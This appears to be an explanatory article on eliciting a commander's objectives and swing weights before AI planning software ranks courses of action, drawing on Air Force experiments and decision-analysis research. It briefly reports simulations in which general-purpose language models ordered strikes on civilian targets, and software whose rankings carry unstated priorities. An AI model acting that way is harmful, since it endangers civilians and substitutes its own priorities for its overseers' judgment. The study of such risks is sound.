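# Eliciting a commander's decision criteria and weights before options are generated

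## How commanders choose between plans, and what changes when software writes them

Eliciting a commander's decision criteria in advance is a proposed safeguard for military planning with artificial intelligence. Before any plan appears, someone asks the commander what the operation should achieve, what it should avoid, and how much of one aim is worth giving up for another. Decision analysts, who study systematic ways to make hard choices, call this structured questioning elicitation. The commander's recorded answers then serve as the standard for judging the plans the software writes. The proposal responds to recent developments in planning software. In 2025 the US Air Force began testing programs that write and rank candidate plans in seconds, and in June 2026 the US Department of War (the Department of Defense under its new name) launched a network of AI agents that gives commanders such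 plans.

### Commanders, staffs and the planning sequence

A commander is the officer who holds legal authority over a military force and answers for what it does. In a large force, no one person can keep track of the enemy, the troops, the ground, the fuel and the orders from above, so a group of officers called the staff divides the work. Each section of the staff keeps a running estimate, which is a regularly updated assessment of its own field, such as intelligence or supply. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, calls the running estimate the basic unit of staff work because it turns raw information into a judgment that a commander can use. But the same writer reports an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without what they need to decide, because their staffs have shown them unrefined data.

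The US Army plans with the military decision-making process, a fixed sequence of seven steps listed in Army Study Guide's *Military Decision Making Process MDMP*. A headquarters receives a mission. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the mission requires. The staff then develops several candidate plans, called "courses of action" (COAs). It analyzes them, typically by wargaming each one against what the enemy might do, and compares them with one another. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the orders. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, quoting the Army's planning manual, calls the method iterative, so a staff may go through the steps more than once.

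Other organizations use the same order with small differences. Marine planners begin with a step they call problem framing, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists the commander's intent and the commander's guidance for developing options among that step's results. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), on large-scale combat, still treats this sequence as the main way a division's staff plans. The steps get unequal attention, however. In the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for staffs, the chapter on analyzing options is 20 pages long and the one on comparing them is four.

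Commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation it should leave behind. The commander also gives the staff planning guidance. The checklist for this guidance in Army Study Guide covers how much risk to take, how to use deception, and which options to look at, in what order of priority. A commander who follows that checklist may have particular plans in mind before anyone asks about criteria.

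A criterion is something the commander wants to achieve or avoid, stated so that the staff can judge options by it. A weight is a number for how much it is worth to move from the worst result to the best on one criterion, compared with doing the same on the others.

In an invented example of how criteria and weights work together, a brigade has to take a bridge. It could assault at night, which would take six hours and leave it with 40 casualties, or cross upstream, which would take 14 hours and leave it with 15. The commander has two criteria, time and casualties. Each plan scores 1 on the criterion where it is better and 0 on the other. Its total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the criterion's weight, so the night assault's total is the weight on time and the upstream crossing's is the weight on casualties. If the weights sum to 1, the assault wins whenever time gets more than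 0.5. The estimates of time and casualties can't determine the choice without the commander's weights. Staffs do this kind of sum, with or without weights, in a table called a decision matrix.

### What the Air Force experiments found

Much of the public evidence on machines in this sequence comes from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these experiments, which usually last two weeks, software developers build planning tools alongside serving battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The first was held in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force claimed that it showed a sevenfold gain in speed, with no more mistakes than humans made.

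In a July 2025 Air Force experiment, six companies and one in-house team had the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a given target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager under time pressure won't read 300 answers and will see only the top of the list, so the rule that ranks the answers strongly influences the choice.

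Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said that the machines could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. In that statement, which appears in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, he did not explain how a program turns a paragraph of intent into a ranking. DefenseScoop also reports that the software often gave reasons for its ranking, which made battle managers more confident. It does not report any check on whether the recommendations with good explanations were themselves good.

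According to the Department, the machines were as accurate as the humans, and one change to one algorithm would have raised valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Major General Robert Claude was less positive in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while a human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but not all of the machines' options were workable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, which made them hard for a reviewer to catch. Estimates of the speed gain also differ. Ohlund put it at sixteenfold, while Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's numbers that the tools wrote options at 400 times the human rate.

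The third round, in September 2025, produced the best-known result. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain now faced broader problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs account, reports that the software produced options in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's options were "viable" and tactically valid. Humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the standard.

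The 97 is the best tool's score, while the 48 describes human performance in general. Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the whole briefing package beforehand, both spreadsheets and text, so that its program could process it. The human planners had about 20 pages to read and an hour to solve problems, and the organizers deliberately put them under stress and chose problems outside their normal training. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified approximations of the real data. Henley notes that organizers also entered the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready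 for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

Even allowing for all that, the software was still much faster, and on well-prepared data the best of it was at least competitive on quality. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the output "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

A viable plan is one that could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, so a commander with dozens of viable plans still has to choose one. At Las Vegas, both the people and the programs received the commander's intent, a statement of purpose, in their briefing package before they generated options, but no weights appear in the published accounts. Ohlund has since said, in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, that the experiments are moving toward problems that have no perfect answer and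 require operators to weigh trade-offs.

### From experiment to Agent Network

The Department of War unveiled Agent Network on June 25, 2026, before those experiments had finished. It is the second of seven projects under the Department's AI strategy. The Department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Agent Network builds on software from Palantir, whose command-and-control technology underlies the Maven Smart System program, and from a newer company, Lumbra. Officials say the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders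 stay in charge of every decision.

FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) says the Defense Department's Agent Network is meant to bring AI agents into battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to execution. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents will recommend courses of action, and the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting. In their announcement, officials did not explain what criteria the agents use to decide which options to present.

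Other systems resemble Agent Network. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) surveys the American programs that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for military decisions. They include Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted for writing options and analyzing adversaries, and Thunderforge, a prototype that drafts operation plans and wargames them automatically. Army researchers have built COA-GPT, which drafts options from a commander's written or spoken guidance. Drinkall separates tools that help a commander see the battlefield from tools that suggest what to do on it. He argues that suggestions change which choices the commander believes are available.

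### A ranked plan before the commander's reasons

When staffs built the options, their slowness gave some protection. They needed hours or days and could hardly start without the commander's guidance, so the commander had to say something about priorities first. Software that scans continuously can show a ranked plan for a development nobody has analyzed yet, before the commander has said what matters in that case.

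One danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation more than it deserves, either by following it against other evidence or by missing what it left out. Another is post-hoc rationalization, which means choosing or adjusting reasons to support an option that is already the favorite. Suppose software ranks the night assault on the bridge first. A commander with automation bias accepts the ranking with little scrutiny. A commander who rationalizes may examine it closely and conclude that time matters most here, and may be right. But an hour earlier the same commander might have put casualties first, and any weight on time above 0.5 puts the night assault on top. An observer can't tell a sincere weight from one chosen to justify the favorite, because both are defensible, and the commander may not be able to tell either.

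All of this can happen without a computer, since staffs have always recommended one option over the rest and a commander can also find reasons to support a trusted colonel's favorite. Software changes how much the commander and staff know about the plan in front of them. The writer in War on the Rocks argues that judging a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from judging one you built from scratch, and that more fluent software can hide a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning. The writer also cites Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on how little protection a human in the loop provides when the screen's design nudges people to defer.

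Software's choices also reflect priorities even if nobody supplies them. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose the military actions. Meta's Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. These were general-purpose models acting alone, without military adaptation, so the figures are weak evidence about any fielded system. Still, the difference makes it hard to believe that software ranks plans neutrally when a commander hasn't set the priorities. Two programs with the same briefing could weigh civilian harm against military gain quite differently, and each could produce good reasons for its ranking.

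Official assurances about human control don't fully address this worry. Claude wants a human in the loop for the foreseeable future to confirm that plans are viable and to make the decision. A commander can use expertise to check that a plan could work, but checking that it serves the right priorities requires a standard from outside the plan. A commander who never set one can judge the software's ranking only by the software's own reasons.

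### The proposed safeguard

*Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends planning exercises with mandatory pauses for reflection, to reduce automation bias and strengthen officers' independent judgment. Elicitation instead changes the order of planning. During mission analysis, before the software generates any options, a staff officer asks the commander about objectives, turns the answers into criteria, and asks how much each matters relative to the others. Someone records the criteria and weights, and the commander or the staff later uses them to judge the software's options. The commander can still choose a lower-ranked plan, but one who had put avoiding casualties first and now wants a night assault that risks more of them would have to explain what had changed.

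Recording a commander's criteria before options are generated helps only if the criteria are precise enough to rule something out and someone is willing to hold the commander to them. Almost any plan can satisfy a criterion as loose as "preserve the force." Even when the criteria are fixed, the commander can interpret them generously, or the staff can skew its estimates until the favored plan scores highest.

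Commanders may also be unable to state their priorities before they have a plan to react to, since people often learn what they care about by looking at what is on offer. Asking them takes time, too. If the software generates options in under a minute and the questioning takes half an hour, the questioning alone takes longer than the human staff in Las Vegas needed to write their options, and a commander under fire will be tempted to skip it.

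## Drawing out objectives before any plan exists

The best-known method for this kind of questioning comes from Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, who calls it value-focused thinking. Keeney defines values as the principles a person uses to judge how desirable any possible result would be. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, he contrasts his method with the usual one, alternative-focused thinking, in which people run into a problem, look for alternatives, and only then think about how to judge them. Keeney considers this backward, because alternatives matter only as means to something the person values.

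His example is air pollution. People who draw up competing air standards have usually compared them by parts per million of various pollutants. If they asked the people with a stake in the result what they cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs. A commander who starts from a ranked list of plans has a similar problem. The list already has columns, perhaps for hours and fuel, and it is easy to judge the plans by those and forget anything else that matters.

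Keeney expects people to go back and forth between values and options, as long as the values come first, and he thinks the method's greatest benefit is the better options it leads to. In Keeney (2021), the first three steps in any decision are defining it, identifying the objectives and creating options. He wants every later step to pursue the values stated at the start.

### Interviewing the commander

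Suppose a brigade has to open a river crossing beside an occupied town whose residents are still living there. Before anyone draws up a plan, a staff officer interviews the commander to find out what matters. Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* explains how to run such an interview, and one reader has summarized it online chapter by chapter.

The interview starts with a wish list, in which the commander names whatever comes to mind and the officer writes it down without arguing. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Your Decisions, Llama-Powered Cement Mixers, and the Lever to Ultimate Freedom* passes on Keeney's advice to try to double the list once the easy answers run out. The officer can help by asking what the commander would want if nothing stood in the way, what is wrong with the situation now, or what others with a stake in the result would want. This commander might begin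 with "get across fast," "seize the high ground" and "keep our losses down." When asked what the townspeople would want, the commander adds that as few of them as possible should have to leave their homes, and when asked about the division, that the brigade should still have fuel and ammunition for its next task.

Keeney also suggests asking people to describe very good and very bad options and explain what makes them good or bad. That prompt is risky here, because a commander who describes a good plan may start to favor it. The officer can ask about good and bad results instead.

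At this point the list mixes ends with means. A fundamental objective, or end, is something the commander wants for its own sake in this decision. A means objective matters only because it helps achieve something else. To sort them, the officer asks of each item, "Why is this objective important?"

A commander might name "seize the high ground" as an objective. Asked why it is important, the commander explains that enemy observers on the ridge can see the crossing site and direct artillery onto it. Asked why that matters, the commander says shelling would kill the engineers building the bridge and stop their work. The commander wants those soldiers to survive and needs no further reason, so keeping friendly casualties low is one final objective. Stopping the work matters because it delays the crossing, so speed is the other. Seizing the high ground is a means to both.

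The officer could go on to ask why speed matters, and the commander might answer that the division needs the road, and then that it needs the road to win the campaign. Keeney has two tests for where to stop. A fundamental objective should be essential, meaning that the options under consideration affect it, and controllable, meaning that the decision covers all the ways the person can influence it. Winning the campaign fails the second test, because a brigade commander influences it through many decisions besides this crossing. "Seize the high ground" is too narrow, because some good plans may not use the ridge.

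Keeney uses carbon monoxide to show how a narrow objective limits the options. The US Environmental Protection Agency could aim to reduce emissions of the gas, its concentration in the air, people's exposure to it, or the harm it does to their health. Each broader aim gives the agency more ways to act, and cutting emissions remains one of them. Similarly, a brigade whose objective is to seize a ridge can only attack it. If its objective is to avoid observed artillery fire, it can also use smoke or cross somewhere else.

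A staff officer alone can't sort means from ends, because the same objective may be a means for one person and an end for another. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of education, where some people want more knowledge only because it will raise their salary and others want it for its own sake.

Next, the officer arranges the ends in a hierarchy that splits each broad objective into its parts. Own casualties might split into killed and wounded, and supplies into fuel, ammunition and bridging equipment. The means go into a separate network diagram, where arrows show cause and effect. For example, an arrow runs from "seize the high ground" to "stop observed fire," and from there to speed and own casualties. Keeping the diagrams separate helps because having fewer wounded is part of having fewer casualties, whereas holding the high ground only makes casualties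 less likely. People often discover missing objectives while drawing the diagrams.

The brigade now has four fundamental objectives: speed, few casualties of its own, few civilians displaced, and supplies left for the next task. To check that the list is complete, the officer can describe two imagined results that are identical on all four and ask whether the commander would still prefer one. If the commander prefers one because the other leaves the town without running water, the list is missing an objective.

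Not every objective needs to become a decision criterion. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) note that a formal comparison can leave out objectives that are relatively unimportant or whose implications are clear without it. They imagine a decision with 30 objectives. Nineteen might help people create options, 12 might cover the concerns of particular stakeholders, eight might screen out poor options, and only five might go into the formal analysis.

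The officer also has to check for double counting by asking whether the commander would still care who controls the ridge if the four ends were held fixed. If not, the ridge should not be a criterion. The invented table below shows what happens if it is included anyway. Each plan is scored out of 10 on each line, higher scores are better, and all lines have equal weight.

| | Take the ridge, then cross | Cross downstream under smoke |
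|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 | 5 |
| Few own casualties | 7 | 6 |
| Few civilians displaced | 3 | 7 |
| Supplies left for the next task | 4 | 5 |
| **Total on the four ends** | **20** | **23** |
| High ground held | 10 | 0 |
| **Total with the means added** | **30** | **23** |

The extra line turns a three-point lead for the downstream crossing into a seven-point lead for the attack on the ridge, although the plans have the same expected results in both totals. The scores for speed and casualties already included the benefits of holding the ridge, so the second total counts them twice. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, gives the same rule, which is to leave means objectives out of the evaluation. A commander who prefers the attack on the ridge could make this mistake, on purpose or not, and tip the total toward it without changing any estimate.

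Some objectives never reach the list because the person would rather not say them aloud. For instance, a commander may care about how the crossing looks to superiors. Keeney recommends that people at least acknowledge such objectives in private and keep them separate from the others. That is harder when the staff keeps a record and may later hold the commander to it, because the commander then has a reason to be less frank.

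### Where military value models get their objectives

Military analysts have used Keeney's method for decades to build value models, which are hierarchies of objectives with a measure for each one and a rule for combining the scores. Analysts often grade these models by where the objectives came from. In the gold standard, they take the objectives from official documents that senior leaders have approved, such as a strategy. In the platinum standard, they interview the senior leaders themselves. In the silver standard, used when the documents are inadequate and the leaders are unavailable, they rely on working groups of people who know the subject.

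For the brigade, the gold source is the division's order, the platinum source is the interview with the commander, and the silver source is the staff. The order alone is rarely enough, because it may specify when the crossing has to open but not how to weigh an extra hour against the number of families displaced.

Official documents can also be inconsistent. For *A Value-Focused Approach to Energy Transformation*, analysts reviewed 44 strategic guidance documents on how the US Department of Defense uses energy. Their objectives overlapped only partly, and many of the documents used the same terms but defined them inconsistently. The analysts had to work out a common set of objectives and define each one before anyone could use them to compare choices across the services.

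The largest military example of the silver standard here is an Air Force model from the 1990s. According to *Air Force 2025 operational analysis* (1998), the Air Force's chief of staff concluded that its long-range planning was broken and ordered a year-long study, Air Force 2025, of the ideas and technologies the United States would need to dominate air and space. *An Operational Analysis for Air Force 2025* (Jackson, Jones and Lehmkuhl, 1996) presents the study's analysis as an application of value-focused thinking. More than 200 military experts took part.

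The analysts named their value model *Foundations 2025* because they saw it as a return to the basics of air and space dominance. They built it from the bottom up. Participants first identified the key verbs for the tasks the force would have to perform in 2025. The team then grouped the verbs with affinity diagrams, a technique for putting similar items together without preset categories. Each group became a higher-level task, and the tasks formed the hierarchy. The finished model added up scores on 134 measures, and the analysts used it to score 43 futuristic system concepts.

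With so many participants, the team was less likely than a single officer to overlook something. But tasks are closer to Keeney's means than to his ends, because a task always serves some further purpose. Tasks suit a comparison of equipment, which exists to perform them, but they would suit the river crossing less well, where the plans differ in how many people would be killed or driven from their homes. The silver standard also replaces the decision-maker's judgment with a group's. The builders report that the results directly supported the study's director and the Air Force's senior leaders, which is evidence that leaders found the model useful but not that it picked the right systems.

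Analysts have applied value-focused thinking to military plans as well as equipment. In *Evaluating Courses of Actions at the Strategic Planning Level* (2013), Ahmet Ozdemir, a Turkish Air Force major, used it to evaluate courses of action. Ozdemir considers this step critical because an organization can't practically start over once it begins executing a plan.

### What people leave off their lists

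Keeney's method rests on the assumption that people produce better objectives when they think about values before options. Leon (1999) tested this in *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking*. Two groups worked on the same decision problem, one building its structure of objectives from values and the other from the alternatives. Leon collected 14 independent assessments for each group and compared the structures. According to Bond and colleagues, the value-focused approach gave a more inclusive picture of the decision. The sample was small, and a more inclusive list of objectives doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice, but the finding supports asking the commander about objectives before the software shows its plans.

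The list of objectives can still be incomplete when plans are kept out of sight. *VDDM*, a dissertation that reviews the literature on value-focused thinking, identifies seven areas where the method falls short in practice, including drawing out people's values and structuring their objectives. Experiments by Bond and colleagues show how large the first of these two problems is.

All three experiments followed roughly the same procedure. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision of their own. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and matched these to the ones they had written. A ticked objective without a match was one the person cared about but hadn't thought of. The table gives the averages per person.

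| Decision | Usable participants | Objectives ticked | Thought of unaided | Recognized only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA program (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA program (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Participants missed about half of the objectives that mattered to them, including important ones. Among the executive students, 79 percent missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 35 percent missed the most important one. These students ranked their objectives about a week after making their lists, so that they would be less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves.

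The internship students hadn't chosen yet and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had thought of 7.4 on average and the ones they had missed 6.8. They gave 4.7 to an ordinary objective that few had ticked.

The master list may have suggested new objectives to participants, or they may have ticked extra items to look thorough. Bond and colleagues answer that participants were anonymous and would have had little reason to rate such extras as important. A made-up objective slipped into the internship ratings also scored only 2.9. If anything, they think their method overstates how well people listed their own objectives, because participants matched items generously. One student, for example, counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts. The bigger limitation, they concede,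 is that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

Seagate Technology, a disk drive maker that Keeney advised in the 1990s, is a closer comparison to a brigade headquarters than business students choosing schools are. It had bought about a dozen software firms and needed a common set of objectives for them. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He let them talk, then prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and their own ambitions, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, but each executive named an average of only 14, or 36 percent, and only one named more than half.

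The 36 percent figure probably overstates how forgetful the executives were. The full list combined the answers of 12 people with different jobs, so nobody could be expected to name all of it. The executives also endorsed the list as a group, whereas the students had ticked items one by one. Still, the executives were motivated, knew their business and had expert help, and no single interview came close to covering what the group agreed it wanted. An interview with a commander alone is likely to miss some objectives too.

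### Prompts that help

Before testing remedies, Bond and colleagues looked for the reasons people overlook objectives. They had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a longer list and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49 percent said their thinking had been too narrow and 36 percent said they hadn't thought hard enough.

The researchers then sorted each master list from the earlier experiments into four categories. In the first experiment, participants thought of 2.60 objectives in their strongest category, compared with 1.84 if they had spread their recall evenly. In their weakest category they thought of 0.58, compared with 1.36. This fits findings from memory research that one item brings related items to mind but moving to a different category takes effort. People also tend to focus on either the near future or the distant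 future and neglect the other. A commander concentrating on tonight's crossing may well forget next week's supplies.

Offering examples to get people started didn't help in an experiment with 158 usable participants. Students who saw four sample objectives before listing their own reasons for choosing an MBA program later recognized an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for unaided students. The examples had apparently fixed their attention on the wrong part of the problem. Students who instead got category headings, such as "personal costs," wrote longer lists than the unaided group (12.7 items against 9.2) but missed just as many objectives.

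Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added another 4.5 after looking at category headings. That experiment had no comparison group, so the extra objectives could have come from the headings or simply from trying again. To separate the two effects, the researchers had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship, an average of 6.39 each, and then gave them different instructions for a second round.

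| Instruction for the second round | Objectives added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Research shows people miss more than half; add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| The same message; add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| The same message; add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| The same message; add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| The same message, with category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

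Politely asking students to check their lists added almost nothing. Telling them that their lists were probably incomplete produced most of the increase, and setting a higher target brought more items. The students rated the added objectives almost as highly as their original ones, 7.23 against 7.28. The figures are counts of items written down, so some additions may repeat earlier objectives in other words. Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to roughly double their lists.

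Students who had already picked an internship did not list more objectives than those still deciding. The 141 who had picked one listed an average of 6.22, and the 154 still deciding listed 6.55, a difference that chance could easily produce.

These results suggest an order for the interview. The commander first writes a list alone. The officer then says that it probably contains about half of what matters and asks for the same number of new objectives. Next, the officer goes through headings such as the brigade, the civilians, the next task and the division. The commander sees a checklist written by a staff officer or a language model only at the end, because seeing it earlier could narrow the commander's thinking, as the sample objectives narrowed the students'. This doesn't have to take long, since the students in the first of the 2008 experiments completed the entire exercise in about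 15 minutes.

Other people can fill some of the remaining gaps. Bond and colleagues advise that each member of a group list objectives independently before any discussion, because people who hear others' ideas drift away from their own. Members should then take turns reading out one objective at a time until the group has a combined list. Listing independently matters more in a headquarters because of rank. Staff officers who have heard the colonel's priorities are likely to repeat them, so the interviewer should collect their lists before the colonel shares those priorities. The commander still decides which of the staff's objectives to adopt. If the logistics officer writes "fuel for the next task," it becomes one of the commander's objectives only when the commander considers it worth giving up time or safety for.

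## Setting ranges and weights without knowing the plans

The interview with the brigade commander produces four criteria for the river crossing: the brigade's own casualties, the hours until the crossing opens, the number of residents displaced, and the days of supply left for the next task. The commander still needs weights to express how many casualties an earlier crossing is worth. A commander can set weights before any plan exists, but people make some well-documented mistakes in doing so. One of these mistakes can reverse the choice between two plans even though the commander's priorities haven't changed.

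### The additive model

Analysts usually combine criteria with the additive value model, V = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ), which Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe as the most commonly used model in the field. Here xᵢ is a plan's result on criterion i, such as 40 casualties. The value function vᵢ converts that result to a number from 0, at the worst end of the range, to 1, at the best. As in the bridge example, the staff multiplies each value by its weight wᵢ and adds the products (Σ). The weights sum to 1, so a plan's total V also falls between 0 and 1. The same weights and value functions apply to every plan, so a staff can set them before it has any plans.

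The value function puts hours and casualties on one scale and shows whether each extra unit matters as much as the last. In *Multiple Objective Decision Making*, Wall and MacKenzie (2015) use the example of an imaginary army buying an early-warning radar, in which the decision-maker rates each additional 100 km of range from 0 to 10. The first two stretches get 10 each, the third gets 8, and the ratings then fall to 0.05 for the tenth. Dividing the running total of the ratings by their sum gives a curve on which going from 200 to 300 km adds about 0.18 and going from 700 to 800 km adds about 0.01. Wall and MacKenzie also accept a straight line between a level that is too little and one that is good enough, which requires only two answers from the decision-maker.

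Adding the scores makes sense only if the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same whatever happens on the others, a condition called preferential independence. Suppose the commander would accept at most five more casualties to open the crossing six hours sooner. That answer should be the same whether the brigade has five days of supply left or one. If the commander says that speed is pointless with one day of supply, because the brigade couldn't move on from the far bank anyway, no single weight on time is right. The staff could replace "hours until the crossing opens" with "hours until the brigade can start its next task", or raise the bottom of the supply range to exclude supply levels that low. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) mentions the second idea as one of the arguments for narrow ranges, since trade-offs are less likely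 to change over a narrow range than a wide one.

### Ranges before there is anything to measure

A commander can't answer whether casualties or time matters more without knowing how much of each is at stake. Almost anyone would wait five minutes to save 500 soldiers, and many commanders would risk one more casualty to save three weeks. Parnell and Trainor call the question inadequately defined. They quote an analyst who used car prices to explain weights to Marines choosing optical equipment. Price may be very important to a buyer, but if the cars on offer differ by only $100, it should get little weight.

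A weight therefore needs a range with fixed ends. Analysts often take those ends from the available options, such as the cheapest and most expensive cars for sale. A commander who hasn't seen a plan can't do that, so the ends have to come from results that some plausible plan might produce. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested this for another reason. They noticed that people readily rank criteria without hearing about any options, and guessed that they do so by imagining a plausible set. If that is right, a commander already has ranges in mind, and the officer's job is to draw them out and write them down.

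Monat lists several sources for the ends of a range. Some ends come from a rule or a customer's specification. Others are the best and worst results the person knows of or could realistically expect. In the river crossing, the division's order might set 72 hours as the latest time for the crossing to open, and the engineers might need 24 hours to bridge the river even without enemy fire. Staff estimates from earlier crossings might run from 10 to 60 casualties. The town has 8,000 residents, and any plan would move the 1,000 or so who live closest to the site. The logistics officer expects the brigade to have between one and five days of supply left.

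The ends of a scale shouldn't be absurd. Monat's example of a useless scale is one for the price of a dozen eggs that runs from zero to $10 trillion. If the staff ran the casualty scale from zero to 5,000, then 20 and 40 casualties would score 0.996 and 0.992. The commander could in theory compensate by putting an enormous weight on casualties, but people rarely adjust their weights that far.

### Swing weighting the crossing

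Swing weighting starts from a crossing that goes as badly as the ranges allow, with 60 casualties, 72 hours, 8,000 people displaced and one day of supply. The officer asks which one of the four the commander would move to its best level if only one could move. The commander picks casualties, and that swing from worst level to best gets 100 points. The officer repeats the question for the other three, and the commander picks time, then displacement, then supply. The officer then asks how much each of these swings is worth compared with the 100 for casualties. The commander gives 80 points for cutting the time from 72 hours to 24, 50 for cutting the number displaced from 8,000 to 1,000, and 20 for having five days of supply instead of one. Dividing each score by the total of 250 gives the weights.

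Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt recommend avoiding the word "importance" in these questions, because people treat importance as a fixed property of a criterion. Instead, the officer can ask how much more the commander would like one step than another.

One more question can also test the points. Time and supply together have 100 points, the same as casualties, so the commander should find it hard to choose between improving both time and supply and only reducing casualties. If the choice is easy, some of the numbers are wrong.

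The plans arrive only now. Plan A is fast, and Plan B is slower and results in fewer deaths. Their scores under straight-line value functions are as follows, with each result's value in brackets.

| Criterion | Worst to best | Points | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own casualties | 60 to 10 | 100 | 0.40 | 40 (0.400) | 20 (0.800) |
| Hours until open | 72 to 24 | 80 | 0.32 | 30 (0.875) | 54 (0.375) |
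| Residents displaced | 8,000 to 1,000 | 50 | 0.20 | 4,500 (0.500) | 3,100 (0.700) |
| Days of supply left | 1 to 5 | 20 | 0.08 | 2 (0.250) | 4 (0.750) |
| **Total** | | **250** | **1.00** | **0.56** | **0.64** |

Plan A's total is 0.40 × 0.400 + 0.32 × 0.875 + 0.20 × 0.500 + 0.08 × 0.250. Plan B wins by 0.08.

The weights also commit the commander to exchange rates. One casualty is worth 1.2 hours, or 280 people displaced, or 0.4 days of supply. The officer should read these rates back before any plan appears, because a commander who gave 80 points to time without much thought may balk on hearing that an hour is worth nearly one soldier killed or wounded.

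The exchange rates also explain why Plan B wins. It has 20 fewer casualties but takes 24 hours longer, and at 1.2 hours per casualty those differences cancel. It also displaces 1,400 fewer people and leaves two more days of supply, and this commander values each of these advantages as much as avoiding five casualties. These two criteria have the lowest weights, but if the commander had forgotten them in the interview, the plans would have tied.

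Straight-line scoring is also an assumption. Suppose the division's main body can't reach the river before hour 48, so opening the crossing earlier helps only a little. The commander might then give hour 48 a value of 0.9 and draw straight lines on either side of it. Plan A's total rises to 0.59 and Plan B's to 0.74, because Plan A gets very little credit for most of the hours it saves.

### Limits that no gain can buy

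The additive model lets a good result on one criterion make up for a terrible result on another. That is intended for hours and supplies, but it is wrong for some things. Suppose the software also proposes Plan C, which is to shell the streets beside the crossing site until the townspeople flee. It opens the crossing in 24 hours with 15 casualties, leaves four days of supply and displaces all 8,000 residents. It gets zero for displacement but still scores 0.74 overall, well ahead of both other plans.

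To stop Plan C by raising the weight on displacement, the commander would have to increase its swing from 50 points to about 86 before Plan B scored higher. That would misstate the commander's priorities among lawful plans, and a slightly better version of Plan C might win anyway. The law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the attacker gains by them, so the staff should remove Plan C before scoring the remaining plans.

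Military models sometimes assume that every plan's legitimacy is acceptable, as Ozdemir did when he ranked invented air plans on continuity, effectiveness, logistics and surprise. He was right to put legitimacy before ranking, but a headquarters can't assume the answer, and a legal adviser has to check each plan. Part of that check can't be reduced to a fixed number, because an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers and commanders have to judge that case by case.

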